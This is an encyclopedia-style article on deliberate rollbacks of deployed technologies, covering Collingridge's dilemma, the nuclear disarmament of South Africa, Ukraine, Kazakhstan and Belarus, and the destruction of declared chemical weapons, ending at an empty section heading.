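# Technologies and capabilities rolled back after deployment

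## What counts as rolling back a deployed technology?

A rollback is the deliberate removal of a technology or capability that was already in use or ready for use. Rollbacks are uncommon, and some of the best known removed things that had looked permanent. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine and Kazakhstan inherited thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and within five years they had sent them all to Russia. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that governments had declared under the treaty banning them. Factories have almost stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and no country has sold leaded petrol for cars since 2021.

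All of these had defenders with money or security at stake, and people still know how to make them all. So it is puzzling that the removals happened at all, and it is not obvious what exactly they removed. Research helps less than one might expect. In their introduction to *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of essays on how technologies end, Koretsky, van Lente and colleagues (2023) blame an "innovation bias". They say historians, economists and sociologists of technology have mostly asked how new technologies arise, and have only fairly recently begun to ask how old ones disappear.

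The definition needs the words "ready for use" to cover South Africa's bombs, which it never used, and most of the chemical weapons, which sat in depots for decades. A rollback also doesn't have to eliminate a technology completely. One essay in the collection counts a technology as declined once people cut its production or use "to a niche degree", and many rollbacks stop there, with exemptions (uses that a ban still allows).

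Many rollbacks also happen in scheduled steps, usually through limits on production and sale, and these are usually called phaseouts. One example is the European Union's removal of incandescent light bulbs. *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) describes how the rules first took ordinary 100-watt bulbs off the market in 2009, then lowered the permitted wattage in steps until September 2012.

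### Five things that can go

A country that "gave up" a technology may have stopped using it, destroyed its stocks, stopped producing more, closed the supporting industry (suppliers, specialised plants and service firms), or lost the knowledge of how to make and work with it. One of these does not automatically lead to the others.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left governments free to make and store them, and several did so for more than half a century. Ukraine shipped away its nuclear warheads but kept the factories and design offices that had built Soviet missiles. Governments shut down production of CFCs, but the gas already in refrigerators and insulating foam stayed there. Road vehicles no longer use leaded petrol, but many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel, so a small industry still makes the additive. South Africa destroyed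 its nuclear bombs and blueprints, but its engineers still remembered their work.

These differences affect how long a rollback is likely to last. A government that has only promised not to use a weapon can reverse that decision almost immediately. One that has destroyed its stocks but kept the production line needs longer to rearm, perhaps months, and one that has closed the plants and let the suppliers go out of business may need years. If a government closes production but keeps its stocks, the stocks shrink as equipment wears out, provided nobody makes more. Knowledge fades slowest and least predictably, and it did not disappear entirely in any of the cases here. The remaining knowledge, people and equipment that would let an actor rebuild are called a latent capability, which is measured by how long rebuilding would take and what it would cost.

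### Restraint, obsolescence and repair

Three other things look like rollbacks and are easy to count as such by mistake.

Restraint before deployment differs from rollback. In the 1970s biologists paused some of the first experiments with recombinant DNA, which join genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The work later resumed under tighter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies manage environmental and safety hazards, treats this as a case where control was unusually easy. Much of the money was public, so funders could attach conditions, and the researchers formed a community small enough to debate the matter among themselves. There was also no product yet for customers to rely on. A successful pause of this kind is good evidence that people can hold back a technology, but much weaker evidence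 that they can take one away from those who already depend on it.

Obsolescence differs from deliberate removal because it requires no decision. New technologies push out old ones, as e-mail has done to much of the letter post, a process the economist Joseph Schumpeter called "creative destruction". Obsolescence and deliberate removal are often hard to separate in practice. Koretsky, in the same collection, thinks that most declines mix deliberate and unplanned causes, and the incandescent light bulb is an example. More efficient bulbs were already on sale before the EU acted, and according to Stegmaier and colleagues the European lamp makers' federation considered proposing a phaseout before any regulation existed. But the incandescent bulb was still the most common kind in European homes. A case teaches little about deliberate removal if the technology would probably have disappeared at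 about the same time without the decision, however strict the law was.

The remaining one is repair of past harm. Stopping CFC production does not remove the CFCs already in the air. A molecule of CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere on average. If the amount decays exponentially, the fraction left *t* years after all emissions end is *e*^(−*t*/100), or about 61% after fifty years. Asbestos in the walls of old buildings doesn't decay on any timescale that matters to the people inside, so somebody has to seal or remove it. Stegmaier and colleagues use "aftercare" for the work that remains when a technology cannot be fully dismantled, with nuclear waste as one of their examples. They add that governing the end of a system may take longer than governing it while it ran.

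CFCs continued to damage the ozone layer after production ended, and the layer has not fully healed, but this does not make the phaseout a failure.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known reason to expect rollbacks to fail comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

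*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could have changed almost anything about it, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then the car was very hard to change.

Collingridge calls what happens in between entrenchment. It is partly technical, because other technologies grow up around the first one and changing it means changing them too. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare the whole arrangement to a train that keeps to its track. Entrenchment is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to come late and fall on everybody. The people who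 benefit therefore have both a reason to defend the technology and the means to do it. Size makes entrenchment worse. Genus and Stirling list long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as Collingridge's signs of a technology that will be expensive to correct.

Collingridge still thought control was possible, and advised preferring "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of it is worth paying for. For example, an engineer in 1908 who could not foresee smog could hardly have worked out the cost of monitoring for it. Croy's own answer is that predictions improve gradually, and that many technologies spend years in a middle stage where people know something about the risks and can still act on it.

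The argument has resurfaced in debates about AI. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) holds that the dilemma is more severe with AI because companies keep deploying systems in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where they may cause serious harm before anyone recognises it. The paper also stresses that Collingridge never called the problem insurmountable.

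The dilemma is wrong if it means that control always fails. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies have greatly reduced pollution from technologies that were already widespread. Regulation typically lags and then catches up. But most of that experience involves changing a technology rather than removing it. Carmakers, for example, had to make exhaust cleaner but could still sell cars. Removing a technology demands far more of the people who depend on it, so cases of removal are a harder test of the dilemma than most environmental regulation.

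Nuclear and chemical weapons also make it possible to test ignorance and entrenchment separately. States always knew these weapons were harmful, because they were designed to be. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why states kept them, so they must have been hard to give up because of entrenchment or the security that governments thought they provided.

CFCs fit Collingridge's sequence much better. They had been sold for decades and were considered safe when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in the 1970s that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone. *Social Control of Technological Risks* groups them with DDT and acid rain as cases where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm after the substance was already in wide use. It argues that such cases have been slower and more contentious than those where the mechanism was familiar from the start, even when the technology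 was new.

Leaded petrol fits Collingridge's argument badly. *ETHYL*, Kovarik's history of the 1920s fight over the fuel, dates the first sales of the Ethyl brand to 1923. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* records that two years later Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference on the new fuel that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease, and predicted that conditions would worsen gradually. Sales continued for decades. A defender of Collingridge could fairly answer that one expert's warning is not settled knowledge, but this answer depends heavily on what "early" and "late" mean, and Liebert and Schmidt note that Collingridge was not very specific about either.

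"Costly and slow" is also a prediction, and the time taken has varied widely. Leaded petrol for cars was last sold 96 years after Henderson's warning. Destroying the declared chemical weapons took 26 years from when the treaty came into force. South Africa dismantled its bombs in under two years. This spread is roughly what we would expect from entrenchment, since the South African programme was small and secret and hardly anyone outside it depended on it, while every motorist and refinery had a stake in petrol. Three cases are far too few to prove that entrenchment explains the difference, though.

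### The main cases

The date of a rollback depends on which event one counts. According to Kovarik, Ethyl-brand leaded petrol was on sale until 1986, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. *DiscGo*, a University of Twente research project on how governments end technologies, dates the rollback of DDT to 2004, when the Stockholm Convention banned farm use worldwide, but the United States had banned most uses in 1972. The peak figures below are round numbers and measure different things (weapons, tonnes in store, tonnes a year), so they give a sense of size but can't be used to rank the cases.

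| Case | Main period of removal | Scale at the peak | What went | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | 1990–1991 | 6 finished bombs | Bombs, blueprints | Highly enriched uranium, engineers' knowledge |
| Nuclear weapons in Ukraine | 1992–1996 | About 1,900 strategic warheads, plus shorter-range weapons | All warheads | Missile industry, nuclear power plants |
| Nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan | 1992–1995 | About 1,400 strategic warheads, plus shorter-range weapons | All warheads | Uranium industry, a contaminated test site |
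| Declared chemical weapons | 1997–2023 | About 72,000 tonnes of agent | Declared stocks, weapons plants | Civilian chemical industry, any undeclared stocks |
| CFCs | 1987–2010 | About 1 million tonnes made a year | Nearly all production for sale | Gas in the air and in old equipment, use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals) |
| Leaded petrol | 1970s–2021 | Nearly all the world's petrol | Lead in fuel for cars | Leaded aviation fuel, lead in soil |
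| DDT | 1970s–2004 | About 36,000 tonnes used in the US in 1959 | Farm use | Spraying against disease-carrying insects |
| Asbestos | 1980s onwards | About 4.8 million tonnes mined in 1977 | Most uses in some 70 countries | Mining and use elsewhere, fibre in buildings |

Most of these cases are on the list because the rollback succeeded, which limits what we can learn from them alone. Even if every successful rollback involved a side payment, meaning money, fuel, technology or some other benefit that an actor receives for joining, that would not show that side payments work, because failed rollbacks can involve them too. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, but it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. If side payments were as common in failures as in successes, they would not explain why some rollbacks succeed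 and others fail. DDT and asbestos provide some contrast, since governments withdrew them only in part, but even they are closer to success than the North Korean deal was.

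## Why did South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan give up nuclear weapons?

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited theirs when the Soviet Union, which had put weapons on their territory, ceased to exist in December 1991. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, a history of the three post-Soviet decisions, Budjeryn (2022) points out that the weapons came first, then the states, and only then a decision about whether to be a nuclear power, which reversed the usual order. The three new governments had to decide what to do with weapons they could only partly use.

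### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa built gun-type bombs, which are about the simplest kind of nuclear weapon. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another, and together the pieces are enough for an explosive chain reaction. In HEU, the isotope U-235 makes up at least 20% of the uranium, and usually about 90% in weapons. A pilot plant near Pretoria began making HEU in 1978, and each bomb needed roughly 55 kilograms. The country's atomic energy agency built the first device, and Armscor, the state arms company, built the others. By the end of 1989, South Africa had six devices and some of the parts for a seventh.

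South Africa planned to build only seven bombs and to keep them secret unless a war in southern Africa went badly. It would then reveal them privately to the United States or another major power, hoping to alarm that country into stepping in. If that failed, the South African government could announce the bombs openly or test one underground.

South Africa feared a war with Soviet-backed forces. Its troops and Cuban troops had both been fighting in Angola since 1975, and because it was under a United Nations arms embargo, it could not count on allies. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, most of this danger had passed. Under an agreement of December 1988, Cuba was withdrawing some 50,000 soldiers from Angola and South Africa was giving up control of neighbouring Namibia. The Soviet Union was pulling back from conflicts across Africa, and in November the Berlin Wall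 fell.

Keeping the bombs also meant staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers and requires every other member to have no nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. South Africa was under heavy sanctions over apartheid. Joining the treaty would not end the sanctions, but it was one of the quicker ways for the government to look respectable, and it would reopen trade in nuclear fuel and technology.

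Soon after taking office, de Klerk asked a small group of officials for a plan to dismantle the country's nuclear bombs, and early in 1990 he ordered them to carry it out. The enrichment plant closed first, on 1 February 1990, ending the supply of new HEU. In July technicians began taking the bombs apart one at a time. Armscor melted down and recast the uranium, then returned it to South Africa's atomic energy agency, which received the last of it in September 1991. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, when the dismantling was nearly over. It joined as a state without nuclear weapons and did not disclose that it had ever had any. Officials later destroyed the blueprints and other design papers. De Klerk first publicly acknowledged the bombs on 24 March 1993, when he told parliament about them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to establish whether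 his account was complete.

In that speech de Klerk attributed the decision to the peace in Angola, Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War. He said the bombs had lost their purpose and were hindering South Africa's foreign relations. He did not mention the explanation many critics preferred, that the white government did not want a black government to inherit the bomb. The African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement led by Nelson Mandela, was likely to win any free election and was friendly with Cuba and Libya.

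The timing fits the charge that the government gave up its bombs to keep them from the ANC. De Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC on 2 February 1990, the day after the enrichment plant closed, and freed Mandela nine days later. The charge also explains why the government destroyed the drawings before anyone outside knew they existed, which de Klerk's reasons don't. A government that merely had no more use for its bombs could have kept the drawings. However, enough uranium for several bombs stayed in the country, and the ANC government took it over in 1994. Since the uranium was the hardest ingredient to obtain, leaving it behind suggests that keeping a bomb from the ANC was not the main aim.

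The explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for a different part of what happened. After peace in Angola the bombs had no use, and South Africa's isolation made them a liability, which would have been reason enough for almost any South African government to get rid of them. The coming transfer of power better explains the hurry, the secrecy and the destruction of the papers. De Klerk could also end the programme without persuading parliament or the public, because it answered directly to the head of government and only a few ministers knew about it.

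### What the Soviet Union left behind

The Soviet Union had about 29,000 nuclear weapons when it collapsed, and more than two thirds of them were in Russia. The figures below for the other three countries are Budjeryn's. Strategic weapons are long-range, and these were carried by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and heavy bombers. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for the battlefield.

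| Country | ICBMs | Warheads on the ICBMs | Heavy bombers | Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | Tactical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19s and 46 SS-24s | 1,240 | 44 | About 600 | About 2,600 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18s | 1,040 | 40 | 370 | Number uncertain |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25s | 81 | None | None | More than 100 |

Ukraine nominally had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world and Kazakhstan the fourth-largest. Published counts of Ukraine's cruise missiles range from 588 to more than 1,000. Soviet commanders secretly began withdrawing tactical weapons from the outer republics in the late 1980s. The last of those in Belarus and Ukraine reached Russia in the first half of 1992, but the argument over the strategic weapons lasted longer.

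### Having warheads and being able to use them

A country with nuclear warheads on its soil may still be unable to fire them, maintain them or replace them when they wear out. Ukraine and Kazakhstan had difficulty with all three, though their difficulties differed.

Soviet engineers had built the strategic forces as a single system, with underground cables running straight to Moscow. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the authority to launch lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the former republics' temporary joint forces. Yeltsin had the "nuclear briefcase", which needed a physical key and a six-digit code to unlock the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, had only a hotline for consultation and a spoken code, which he shared with the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine. The general was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow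 without that code. Kravchuk might have been able to prevent a launch if the general stayed loyal, but he could not have ordered one. He also wanted a "blocking button" that would stop a launch mechanically, but the head of the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told him that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement.

Ukrainians had physical custody of the warheads in Ukraine's central stores, though they had no means of firing them. *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses a book in which Budjeryn wrote that Moscow still ran these stores. Steven Pifer, who had helped negotiate for the United States, recalled Ukrainian officials telling him in 1993 that only Ukrainian personnel guarded them, and retired Russian officers later confirmed this. Budjeryn checked his account against a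 Ukrainian missile general's memoir and agreed that he was right. Custody strengthened Ukraine's position because people who hold a warhead have time to open it, study it and perhaps get round its locks.

The tactical weapons may not have had locks at all. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian scholar writing in the same forum, cites a Russian general in charge of warheads who said that Russian forces were not fully equipped with code locks until 1993. She infers that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had no locks, or that Moscow couldn't be sure they did, and that this was why Moscow wanted them back so urgently.

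Warheads also age, and only Russia could service or replace the Soviet ones. Ukraine mined uranium but could not enrich it, and got only as far as a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. It also had no plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It did have an enormous missile industry. The Pivdenmash factory in Dnipro had built the SS-18 and SS-24 missiles, and Russia relied on it to maintain the SS-18s still on duty in Russia. The chief designer of Pivdenne, a missile design bureau in the same city, suggested that Ukraine maintain those missiles in exchange for Russia maintaining the warheads in Ukraine. Kazakhstan had plenty of uranium ore and a plant that made reactor fuel, but no missile industry, and most of the officers at its missile bases were Slavs whose loyalty the new state could not be sure of.

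Even working ICBMs would have suited Ukraine badly. In the interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022), Budjeryn notes that they had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more because the Soviet Union had built them to reach the United States. They could threaten Vladivostok from Ukraine, but that would have been a weak deterrent against Russia. The problem applied less to the bombers' cruise missiles, which had much shorter ranges.

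### Why Kazakhstan settled sooner

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb at Semipalatinsk, in the Kazakh steppe, in August 1949. By 1989 it had carried out some 456 tests there, 116 of them above ground, which had harmed people living nearby. That year the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded Nevada-Semipalatinsk, an anti-testing movement that drew wide support. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the republic's leader, closed the site on 29 August 1991, exactly 42 years after the first explosion.

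For several months, Nazarbayev resisted full disarmament despite public anger over nuclear testing. The NPT defines a nuclear power as a state that made and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. Nazarbayev argued that Kazakhstan qualified because weapons had been tested there since 1949, and in January 1992 he told France's foreign minister that it would join the treaty as a nuclear state. His officials later called it a "temporary" nuclear state. Budjeryn doubts that he wanted a working deterrent. She thinks he may have been putting off a decision, or looking for something to bargain with before a visit to Washington in May.

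The American secretary of state, James Baker, told Nazarbayev that the treaty had no third category. Nazarbayev then asked for an American promise of immediate help if anyone attacked Kazakhstan, but did not get it. A collective security treaty that Kazakhstan signed on 15 May with Russia and several other former Soviet republics made it easier for him to give way, because it put Kazakhstan under Russian protection. So did Chevron's negotiations to develop the huge Tengiz oil field on the Caspian, an investment he badly wanted. He finally proposed that Russia keep its own weapons in Kazakhstan under Russian control. This would have been legal, since the United States stations weapons with its allies on the same basis, but President George H. W. Bush's administration wanted the weapons removed while it still had the chance. On 19 May Nazarbayev promised in writing to remove them all within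 seven years.

Four days later, in Lisbon, the United States and the four post-Soviet nuclear states signed a protocol to START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range weapons. The Lisbon Protocol was a compromise. It recognised Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as successors to the Soviet Union alongside Russia, which flattered the three new governments, and it committed them to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan's parliament ratified START in July 1992, before any other signatory. It waited until December 1993 to approve the NPT, partly to make sure it received whatever Ukraine negotiated.

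Kazakhstan settled sooner mainly because it trusted Russia more and because Nazarbayev could decide alone. Nationalists protested outside parliament, and a former foreign minister pleaded with him not to yield, but they had little power. Anger over the nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk helped Nazarbayev defend a decision he had reached largely for other reasons. When critics said he had capitulated, the government released secret records of the tests' effects.

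### Ukraine's bargaining

Ukraine renounced nuclear weapons before it became independent. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, declared that the country intended to become neutral and would not accept, make or acquire them. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against everything nuclear, and against Moscow for covering it up. Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped draft the declaration, had another reason: he thought Moscow would never fully give up control of a republic that housed part of its nuclear forces.

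Ukraine became independent much sooner than the drafters had expected, and was soon quarrelling with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet based there. In February 1992 Kravchuk suddenly stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, saying he had no proof Russia was destroying them. The shipments resumed in April, after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukraine verify their destruction. That same month the Rada demanded security guarantees in return for disarming.

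From then on Ukraine claimed to own the weapons, as a successor to the Soviet Union with the same rights as Russia. Western officials often took this to mean that it wanted to keep them. According to Budjeryn, most Ukrainian leaders claimed ownership so that Ukraine could expect payment for the weapons, have a say in what happened to them, and be Russia's equal, which mattered a great deal to a country just out of an empire. Some members of the Rada wanted to go slowly and keep the 46 SS-24s for the time being, but hardly anyone argued for a permanent deterrent. The best-known exception, a retired missile general named Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to operate the missiles jointly with Russia and was mainly worried about the United States.

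Talks between Ukraine and Russia broke down in September 1993 over which warheads their agreement would cover. The Russian draft covered "all" the warheads in Ukraine, while the Ukrainians wanted only those covered by START, which would have left out those on SS-24 missiles. In November the Rada ratified START but rejected the Lisbon Protocol article that obliged Ukraine to join the NPT. The United States and Russia refused to accept a ratification with so many conditions. By then the Clinton administration had offered to mediate, and the talks became three-way.

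According to Pifer, the American side had to answer four questions to Ukraine's satisfaction: who would protect Ukraine once the weapons were gone, who would pay for the uranium in them, who would pay to destroy the missiles and silos, and where and under what conditions the destruction would take place. Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed on the answers in the Trilateral Statement, signed in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them and supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations equal in value to the uranium it received. A secret annex extended this compensation to the tactical weapons that had already left Ukraine. The United States would pay to eliminate the missiles, silos and bombers. Once Ukraine had joined the NPT, it would receive security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States.

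The fuel was valuable to Ukraine, which was short of energy and suffering from hyperinflation. Paying Ukraine also amounted to admitting that it was giving up something of its own. Even so, the Rada held out for most of another year. Leonid Kuchma, who had once run Pivdenmash, became president in July 1994 and within weeks was talking about keeping the SS-24s with conventional warheads. The Rada voted to join the NPT on 16 November, after the United States had agreed to put the security promises in a separate document. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996.

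### An assurance is not a guarantee

That document was the Budapest Memorandum, which the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Britain and the United States signed on 5 December 1994. Kazakhstan and Belarus received similar ones. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to threaten or use force against it, and not to put economic pressure on it for their own advantage. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear power. They would ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if anyone threatened or attacked it with nuclear weapons, and they would consult if questions arose about any of these commitments.

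The American negotiators insisted on calling the commitments in the Budapest Memorandum "assurances". In diplomatic usage, a security guarantee is a promise to defend another country, with troops if necessary, as NATO members promise one another. An assurance is mostly a promise about one's own conduct, such as not attacking the country. The only commitment that went further was the promise of help through the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. But the Ukrainian and Russian versions of the text used the word for "guarantees", which helps to explain why many Ukrainians later felt that Britain and the United States had broken their word.

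Budjeryn told Arms Control Today that Ukraine's negotiators had wanted either a binding treaty or stated consequences for a breach, and knew they were getting neither in the Budapest Memorandum. Most of its clauses repeated existing documents such as the UN Charter, and only the promise to consult was new. In the act by which Ukraine joined the NPT, the Rada declared that it would regard any use of force against Ukraine's borders by a nuclear state as "extraordinary circumstances", the treaty's condition for withdrawing. Ukraine has never invoked this declaration to withdraw.

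Russia broke the memorandum in 2014, when it seized Crimea and sent forces into eastern Ukraine. Ukraine invoked the consultation clause, and the signatories arranged to meet in Paris on 5 March. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend, so the American and British ministers issued a statement of support for Ukraine. The day before, Vladimir Putin had suggested that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

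Britain and the United States kept the letter of their promises, since neither attacked Ukraine and both took part in consultations. Budjeryn complains that they then stopped invoking the memorandum. They later sent Ukraine weapons worth billions of dollars, but did not present them as an obligation to a country that had disarmed. In 2022 she thought it was not too late to revive the memorandum and make it the basis for that support.

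### Did Ukraine give up a usable deterrent?

In the summer of 1993, the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. He wrote that Ukraine could not hold off a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional forces, and that no Western government would promise to fight for it. He concluded that nuclear weapons were the most reliable way to prevent a war between Russia and Ukraine, and that the United States was wrong to press Ukraine to disarm.

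Budjeryn and Pifer reply that Ukraine had no deterrent to keep. It could not launch the missiles or maintain the warheads, and it would have had to build enrichment and weapons plants while its economy was collapsing. If it had tried, it would have lost Western aid and loans, and its new partnerships with the United States and NATO. Both stress that a Ukraine that had kept the bomb might have been poor, isolated and perhaps more dependent on Russia, rather than simply today's Ukraine with nuclear weapons added.

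These replies are strongest for the 1990s. Budjeryn herself accepts that Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons with some effort, and that it had the know-how to build the missing plants but not the money. South Africa had learned to enrich uranium under an arms embargo. Twenty years passed between the Budapest Memorandum and the seizure of Crimea, a long time for a country with uranium mines, missile factories and thousands of nuclear engineers.

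It is harder to say whether Ukraine could have got through the first few of those years, because Russia would have had strong reason to act before the weapons became usable. Sinovets quotes a Russian threat, recorded in an American intelligence report of March 1992, that weapons left in Ukraine "may be destroyed at their current locations". South Africa had built its bombs in secret, while Ukraine would have been taking over well-known missiles as Washington and Moscow watched. A half-finished deterrent might have frightened Russia off or led it to start the war earlier. Yuri Kostenko, who led the resistance to disarmament in the Rada, thought that even unusable weapons made Ukraine safer than having none, and this is difficult to disprove.

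The invasions of 2014 and 2022 showed that Mearsheimer had been right about the danger from Russia and about how far the West would go to defend Ukraine, but they have no bearing on whether Ukraine could have afforded a nuclear arsenal in 1994. Pifer admits that American and Ukrainian officials failed to foresee the invasions. He writes that if Kyiv had seriously believed an invasion was coming, the outcome "could well have turned out differently". Budjeryn still thinks that disarming was right, but says it has become much harder to persuade Ukrainians of that.

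The evidence suggests that Ukraine gave up a good start towards a deterrent, and a very good bargaining position, but not a deterrent it could have used. Other governments may not draw this distinction. Many people remember Ukraine as having had the world's third-largest arsenal, traded it for written promises and then been invaded by Russia, one of the signatories. Any government asked to disarm in return for assurances will have heard that version.

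### Belarus

Belarus disarmed the most willingly. Chernobyl's fallout had contaminated about a fifth of its territory, and its parliament voted to join the NPT in February 1993 without asking for anything in return. An American negotiator compared persuading it to "kicking open an open door". But Alyaksandr Lukashenka, elected president in 1994, halted the withdrawal in July 1995 with 18 missiles left, arguing that Belarus and Russia would soon unite anyway. Russia wanted its missiles back and had to persuade him to resume. The last ones left in November 1996.

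Lukashenka is still in power, and he has since helped to undo the withdrawal. A referendum in February 2022 removed the constitution's commitment to be nuclear-free, and in March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. In May 2026 the two armies rehearsed using them. Militarnyi's *Russia Claims Nuclear Warheads for Iskander-M Delivered to Belarus* reports that, according to the Russian defence ministry, warheads for short-range missiles went to temporary storage sites near a Belarusian missile brigade. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes these as mock deliveries.

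Russia has also sent Belarus a longer-range missile, the Oreshnik, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Lukashenka said it went on duty there on 17 December 2025. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis and two colleagues, 2025) uses satellite images to identify a likely base at a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. It puts the missile's range at about 3,500 kilometres, enough to cover nearly all of Europe.

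It is still uncertain whether Russia keeps any nuclear warheads in Belarus. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, judge that a warhead storage site there "appears to be nearing completion", and they have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps tactical warheads on their launchers anywhere. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at a UN research institute, doubted that any warheads had arrived, according to Pozirk's *UN researcher doubts presence of Russian nukes in Belarus*. He thought the nearest were probably in storage in Russia's Bryansk region, just across the border. Warheads under Russian control would not make Belarus a nuclear power under the NPT, just as they would not have made Kazakhstan one in 1992.

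## How were the world's declared chemical weapons destroyed?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans its 193 members from developing, making, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires any member that has them to destroy them. Russia and the United States accepted the same ban as every other member, whereas they kept their own nuclear arsenals while persuading Ukraine and Kazakhstan to give up theirs.

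On 7 July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) announced that its inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent its members had declared (OPCW, 2023). According to Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, so the two held well over nine tenths of the total. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya and Syria declared much smaller stocks, as did a country that asked the OPCW not to name it, which most specialists take to be South Korea.

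### How the Convention works

A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, the places where it stores them and the plants that made them. Inspectors visit the depots to check the declaration against what is there, and later watch the destruction. *Celebrating a milestone*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the United States and the Soviet Union had already worked out some of these procedures in two agreements of 1989 and 1990.

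The original members had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten, by April 2007. A member that fell behind could ask for up to five more years. Governments also had to demolish their weapons plants or, with permission, convert them to civilian use. Inspectors still return to some of the converted plants, and recently visited one in Russia and one in Iraq.

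The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if somebody means to kill or harm people with it, so nobody can escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The same chemical can also be legal for one use and illegal for another. Police may use tear gas on rioters, for example, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because these could make weapons or their ingredients. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 11 were to Schedule 1 sites and 130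 were to plants that make no listed chemicals but could perhaps be adapted to do so. The director-general warned that travel costs and worsening security might prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 visits planned for 2026.

All of these are visits to places that a government has declared. For anywhere else, the Convention provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand one at short notice, at any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. There is no public record of any member requesting one. An accuser would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would have helped to clear the country it suspected.

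### Why the United States finished last

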